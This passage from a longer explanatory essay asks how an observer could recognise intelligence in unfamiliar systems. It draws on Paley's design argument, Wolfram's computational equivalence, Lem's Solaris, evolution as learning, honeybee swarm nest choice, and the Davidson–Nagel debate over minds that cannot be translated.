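Readers objected that the argument resembled William Paley's, which held that living things, like watches, must have a designer. Natural selection can make well-fitted parts without any intelligence. For example, it gave young planthoppers interlocking gear teeth on their hind legs and electric eels the ability to generate currents. Yudkowsky replied that people who made Paley's argument were right that living things are highly optimised but wrong about the cause. The visitor therefore has evidence of an optimising process, but that process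 might be evolution.

Another objection was that the observer needs to know what nature produces on that planet. A pile of rubbish looks artificial to people because they know what the Earth looks like without people. Complexity is a poor guide, since an exact description of a heap of mud would be very long. A salt crystal with twelve five-sided faces would be simple to describe but very suspicious, because salt normally forms cubes.

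The objections are about probabilities. Suppose the visitor begins with odds of 1 to 100 that an intelligence made the object. If intelligent makers are 1,000 times as likely as local nature to produce meshing gears, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour. If animals on the planet often grow gears, so that makers are only twice as likely to produce them, the odds are still 50 to 1 against. She can improve her estimate by studying the planet's rocks and wildlife before judging the object.

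Even a correct verdict would be about the machine's maker. A clock is good evidence of a clockmaker, but it doesn't predict anything or learn from its mistakes. The visitor has to test the machine itself to find out whether it is intelligent.

### Is complex behaviour enough?

Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, doubts that there is any general difference between intelligence and other physical processes. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he imagines a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns. It sends a probe, and the pattern changes slightly. It sends another, and soon there is a kind of conversation. The same spacecraft then visits Earth and exchanges signals with a mobile phone mast. Both exchanges are physical processes that turn one signal into another, though most people would see intelligence only behind the second.

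Very simple programs can produce extremely complicated behaviour. Rule 30, for example, can be written on a single line, but it generates numbers that look random. Wolfram infers that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process, including a brain. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. On this view the weather is an alien intelligence, and people fail to recognise it because its computations have no evident connection to human purposes.

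The principle is a broad, unproven generalisation from experiments with simple programs. If it is right, complicated behaviour is nearly everywhere, so an observer should stop treating it as evidence of intelligence. But two equally sophisticated processes can still do different things. A computer showing a screensaver could run a chess program, but it isn't choosing chess moves. The test concerns what a process does with information about its surroundings. A storm could be as complex as a brain without any part of it predicting the storm's effects.

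Wolfram could answer that the predictions are there in a form that people can't yet translate. But with enough freedom in the translation, one could find predictions in a wall, so Millhouse's criterion requires the interpreting program to be short. The spacecraft could also experiment by warming one edge of a swirl every time the swirl drifted north, and warming a second, similar swirl equally often but at random times. After the heat had dispersed, it could compare how often each swirl drifted north. A lasting difference would be a reason to stay and investigate. If both swirls drifted just as before, they might be ordinary weather, or they might not have sensed the heat.

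## Could there be intelligence that the test can never detect?

If both swirls drifted just as before and the spacecraft flew on, its crew could have missed intelligence in two ways. The swirls might have a model, predict with it and revise it without doing anything the crew's instruments could detect. Or they might be intelligent in some way that involves no prediction or revision. Better instruments could reveal a hidden model, but the test would still miss intelligence that doesn't need one.

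### A mind that is never surprised

A creature revises its model only when a prediction fails, so a creature born with a perfect model would never revise it and would fail a test that required revision. It therefore makes sense to require only the ability to revise, which a creature can have without ever using it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has dropped it.

To see the ability, an experimenter has to make a prediction fail. Tossing a coin isn't enough, because a creature that expects heads half the time isn't wrong when heads comes up. She has to change the rule, for instance by swapping in a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Even then, an experienced creature may seem not to notice. Suppose it has seen 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, and estimates the chance of heads by counting. After 100 tosses of the new coin, 90 of them heads, its estimate is

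5,090 / 10,100 ≈ 0.504

It would need more than 3,300 tosses to reach 0.6. A creature that had allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of someone swapping in such a coin would already think a swap more likely than not after 18 heads in the first 20 tosses. So a long delay may show only that the creature had never considered this kind of change.

An experimenter could never observe a failed prediction in a creature that foresaw everything she might do. But if she could alter its model, she could insert a false prediction and see whether the creature dropped it after experience.

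### A mind that hardly acts

Suppose a creature thinks constantly but makes only one movement a year, either left or right. Each movement can give an observer at most one bit of information. In the earlier example, recovering a model of 20 states and 5 actions took 20,000 bets. Even if the creature could answer each bet with a single movement, that would take 20,000 years.

Doing nothing can also be an intelligent choice. Someone standing on thin ice may keep still because she predicts that any step will break it. An observer can look for such a reason by making it dangerous to stay still. If the creature moves only then, the observer has some evidence that its stillness was a choice.

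A creature that can't move at all is a harder case. In *What Is It Like to be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, and doubts that this implies anything about its behaviour. Intelligence, as defined here, is more closely tied to action because it concerns how well a system can achieve goals. A paralysed person is still intelligent, since she could achieve many goals if someone connected her brain activity to a cursor on a screen. If no such connection could ever let a mind affect anything, that mind might still have a rich inner life, but it would not count as intelligent under this definition.

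### An ocean that answers

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent more than a century studying an ocean that covers a planet. The ocean builds structures as large as continents, which soon dissolve. The planet circles two suns on an orbit that ought to be unstable, and the ocean seems to keep it steady. After researchers on a station hovering near the planet's surface bombard the ocean with X-rays, living copies of people from their memories appear on board, including a copy of the dead wife of the narrator, Kris Kelvin.

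The steady orbit, though impressive, may not require a world model, since a governor keeps an engine steady without one. The copies are better evidence of a mind, because the ocean must have obtained detailed information from each person's brain to make them. But an echo also returns something of a person's own to her, without predicting how she will react.

Kelvin unintentionally runs something like an experiment on whether the ocean revises its behaviour. He tricks the copy of his wife into a rocket and launches it, and after he next sleeps another copy arrives, with no memory of the first. If the ocean wanted him to accept his visitor, it doesn't seem to have learned from the failure. If it wanted to see what he would do, the launch wasn't a failure. It might also have no goal and produce a copy whenever one is missing, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. The scientists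 can record the ocean's responses, but they can't say what would count as a mistake. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is different from finding that the ocean has no mind.

### Natural selection as a learner

Natural selection is a puzzling case, even though biologists know a great deal about how it works. It has produced eyes, wings and brains, yet no step in the process involves predicting what a mutation will do. If intelligence means finding good solutions to hard problems, natural selection seems to be intelligent even though it fails the prediction condition.

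Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution can learn. In learning theory, a series of small improvements can store knowledge from past experience that directs later behaviour towards good results. They think new results formally linking this theory to evolution might explain how living things become better at evolving, and perhaps why evolved designs look so intelligent.

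A simple calculation shows one resemblance. Suppose 20% of a population carries a variant that leaves 1.5 offspring on average, while the rest leave 1. The average over the whole population is 1.1, so the variant's share in the next generation is

new share = old share × offspring / average offspring = 0.2 × 1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 0.27

Bayes' rule has the same form. A hypothesis gains probability if it made the evidence more likely than the hypotheses did on average. An observer could therefore interpret each variant as a hypothesis about the environment, and its share of the population as the degree of belief in that hypothesis. But this is an interpretation map, and nothing in the population has to calculate the average.

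Selection can also shape which new variants arise. Suppose the two halves of a bird's beak have to match, but the best length changes from time to time. If separate genes make each half long or short at random, half the chicks have mismatched beaks. A gene that ties the two lengths together prevents this, so it tends to spread. If ten pairs of parts had to match, only one chick in 1,024 would get them all right by chance, but every chick would if genes linked the parts in each pair.

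*Evolutionary Connectionism* describes an analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues of genes that link traits in this way. A positive link evolves when selection favours two traits together, and a negative link evolves when it favours one but acts against the other. The paper describes this as equivalent in function to a kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison goes back to Donald Hebb's idea about neurons, often summarised as "cells that fire together, wire together". *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* quotes the genetic version, "genes that are selected together wire together".

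A lineage can sometimes use what it has stored to cope with conditions it has never met. *How to fit in* models cells whose gene networks evolved in varied environments but had not met every combination of conditions. In some cases, the evolved cells responded well to the missing combinations, much as a learning system can infer a whole function from some of its points. This goes against the usual view that selection cannot prepare a lineage for future conditions.

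Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, replied to Watson and Szathmáry with the slogan "used together, fused together". It refers to gene fusion, a mutation that joins two genes into one. If genes that work together are more likely to fuse, mutation would carry information about what has been useful, as selection does, and an account of how evolution learns would have to include both.

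The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016) proposes that evolution may have been very smart to find building blocks that made it easy to produce a structure as complicated as the eye. People usually infer instead that if small improvements can produce such a structure, a dumb process was enough. Good building blocks are evidence of a successful search, but a search can succeed without foresight.

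These results make it reasonable to say that a lineage stores information about its environment and corrects that information, so it comes close to meeting the model and revision conditions, but they don't show that the lineage predicts. A lineage that copes with new combinations of conditions resembles the driver who had stored only that turning left usually leads to the market. If a familiar response becomes harmful, some members of the lineage must suffer the harm before the lineage can change, just as the driver had to make a failed trip before he could change his route.

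### A swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of bees leave with a queen and hang in a cluster while scouts look for a new nest. A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance. Other scouts learn where the site is from the dance's repeated straight runs. Within a few days, the swarm flies to one of the sites.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose. They took swarms of about 7,500 bees to a nearly treeless island off Maine and gave each one five nest boxes. All the boxes had the same small entrance, but one held 40 litres, which the bees like, and the others only 15, which they will accept. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If swarms picked boxes at random, the probability of this result would be

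5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064

The swarms didn't simply take the first acceptable box. In one trial, the swarm found the large box last, nearly four hours after the first small one, and still chose it. The swarm that chose wrongly had also found the large box, but its scouts hardly danced for it, for unknown reasons. Seeley and Buhrman caution that they judged the boxes' quality by the bees' own preferences and had not yet measured whether colonies do better in the larger ones.

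The comparison between sites seems to happen in the swarm as a whole. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* reports that most bees never visit a site, and most of the others visit only one. *Collective decisions and cognition in bees* (1999) found that the decision comes from a self-organised process, without a direct comparison of sites.

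The dances make this possible. In one swarm that Seeley and Buhrman filmed, scouts performed 43 dances for a large box, averaging 37.5 waggle runs each, and 13 for a small one, averaging 14.2 each. The large box therefore received about 1,610 runs, nearly nine times the small box's 185. The boxes' locations can't explain the difference, because the researchers swapped the sizes of the boxes halfway through.

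*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for how such differences grow into a decision. With two sites, let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to each, and *U* the share still uncommitted. Then

rate of change of *A* = γ*U* − α*A* + ρ*UA* − β*BA*

The terms represent scouts that discover site A for themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts recruited by dances, and scouts that give up after "stop signals" from supporters of B. When enough scouts support one site, the swarm goes there, and no scout has to know about both sites. Suppose *U* is 0.7, *A* is 0.1 and *B* is 0.2, and the recruitment rate ρ is 0.9 per hour for A and 0.3 for B. Site A then gains 0.063 recruits per hour and B gains 0.042, as fractions of all the scouts, so the better site is catching up although it began with half as many supporters.

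An observer who tested single scouts would therefore miss the comparison, because she had drawn the boundary too narrowly. Testing the whole swarm gives better but still incomplete evidence. The number of scouts at each site represents how good a home it would be, so it works somewhat like a prediction of what moving there would bring. The swarm also responds when a site changes. In an earlier experiment with two boxes, Seeley and Buhrman enlarged the entrance of a swarm's favourite box. Scouts abandoned it and gathered at the smaller box, and the swarm took off towards that box 58 minutes after the change.

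The swarm received new information about the present state of a box, like a driver learning that a road has closed. This doesn't show that the swarm can correct its assumptions about what makes a good home. To test that, an experimenter would have to let swarms move into boxes that looked ideal but flooded, then see whether they judged similar boxes differently next time. Seeley and Buhrman's swarms never found out how their choices turned out, because the researchers kept each queen caged and the swarms couldn't move without her.

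### Davidson's argument

People can make sense of a swarm's choice because they know what a home is for. Donald Davidson argued that if we could never make any sense of what something did, we would have no grounds for thinking it had a mind. His argument in Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, is about languages:

1. A set of concepts goes with a language, so a mind with wholly alien concepts would have a language that we couldn't translate.
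2. To make sense of such a language, we need a way to recognise a language without translating it.
3. One suggestion is that a language organises the world or our experience. But organising requires separate things to arrange, as someone tidying a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If we can say which things an alien language arranges, it must be at least partly like ours.
4. Another suggestion is that a language fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
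5. We understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true only by translating them. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the first.
6. The idea of a wholly untranslatable language therefore makes no sense.

Imagining a chain of translators doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that she can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson replies that we would have to ask how we knew she was translating, and would begin to doubt our translation of what she said.

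Extending the conclusion from languages to minds requires a further premise, that nothing has thoughts unless an interpreter could work out what they are. Davidson's account of interpretation supports this premise. Someone who hears an unknown language knows neither what the speakers mean nor what they believe, and she needs each to work out the other. She can begin only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them and fairly consistent, which is called the principle of charity. It follows, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, that if she cannot find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, "there is nothing to interpret".

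The philosopher Kirk Ludwig identifies a strong assumption behind the argument, that any speaker could in principle interpret any other in any environment. The function of language may be communication, but that doesn't obviously guarantee that creatures with different senses and lifespans could understand each other. It is also unclear what the argument implies about creatures that don't speak. Some readers think Davidson denied that they have thoughts, while others think he meant only that nobody could confirm that they do. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes his view that beliefs are best understood by their role in making choices rational. An observer can study the choices of a creature that never speaks.

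### Nagel's reply

Nagel thinks reality may include things people could never conceive. His example is the bat, which finds its way by listening to the echoes of its own cries. People can describe how this works, but they can't imagine what it is like for the bat. Martians might be just as unable to imagine what it is like to be human, but they would be wrong to conclude that human experience has no precise character. We know this because we are human. Nagel argues that we likewise shouldn't dismiss facts about other minds merely because our own minds can't represent them.

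Nagel applied this to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes Nagel's comparison with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can't grasp some things that other adults understand, so there might be beings who understand things that we can't. Edward objects that the comparison makes Nagel's view intuitive but doesn't answer Davidson's reason for rejecting it, which is the link between truth and translation.

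Edward also thinks the two views may be compatible. A child who knows the rules of chess might ask why a player has resigned. Adults could explain that the player's opponent can force checkmate in four moves, and show how. The child might know every word of the explanation but never be able to follow it. A superior being's thoughts might likewise be translatable into our language but too complicated for any of us to understand.

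Bats show that a mind can be partly beyond our imagination without being hard to detect. An experimenter can move an obstacle and watch whether the bat avoids it, without knowing what echoes are like for the bat. Nagel's examples therefore support the claim that the test leaves out facts about experience more than the claim that it misses intelligence.

On Davidson's view, if no interpretation of a system could ever succeed, there is no hidden mind that the test has missed. But an actual failure shows only that the attempts so far have not worked, and the scientists on Solaris might have needed another century. On Nagel's view, a mind could be there even if every possible attempt failed. That possibility doesn't make it likely that any particular rock has a mind. Suppose an observer thinks an object has a one in 1,000 chance of having a mind, and that every mindless object would fail the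 test, as would half of all minds. If the object fails, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. If she instead believed that every mind of the kind she was considering would fail, the result would not change her estimate for such minds.

### Missed minds and disputed words

Davidson gives an example of a disagreement that might be about either facts or words. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

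The same approach works for disputes about intelligence. We can give both sides a full description of how the system works and what it would do in other circumstances, without using the word "intelligent". If one side then changes its mind, the disagreement was about the system, and if the system failed an earlier test, the test may have missed its intelligence. If both sides accept the description and still disagree about whether the system is intelligent, they disagree about what "intelligent" means.

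By this criterion, the minds that are never surprised or hardly act are problems of detection, because an observer could find out what they predict by looking inside them. The ocean on Solaris is one too, at least for an observer who could learn to interpret what she found there. The swarm is only partly a problem of detection. Whether it would learn from a flooded nest is a question of fact, but two biologists who knew the answer could still disagree about whether to call a colony with no bee in charge intelligent.

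The dispute about whether natural selection is intelligent is mostly about what "intelligent" means. Biologists are still finding out how well evolved lineages cope with new conditions, but someone can call evolution intelligent without believing that it foresees anything. The better definition depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know which systems can adjust to a danger before it harms them has good reason to exclude natural selection, while someone who wants to explain where well-made things come from has reason to include it.

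The criterion can't settle the dispute between Davidson and Nagel, because it assumes that both sides can understand a full description of the system. Nagel thinks some facts about a mind might be missing from any description people could give. Davidson also doubted that any general principle could always separate a difference in beliefs from a difference in concepts. Even two people with the same description might therefore not agree on whether they differed in their beliefs or in their concepts.
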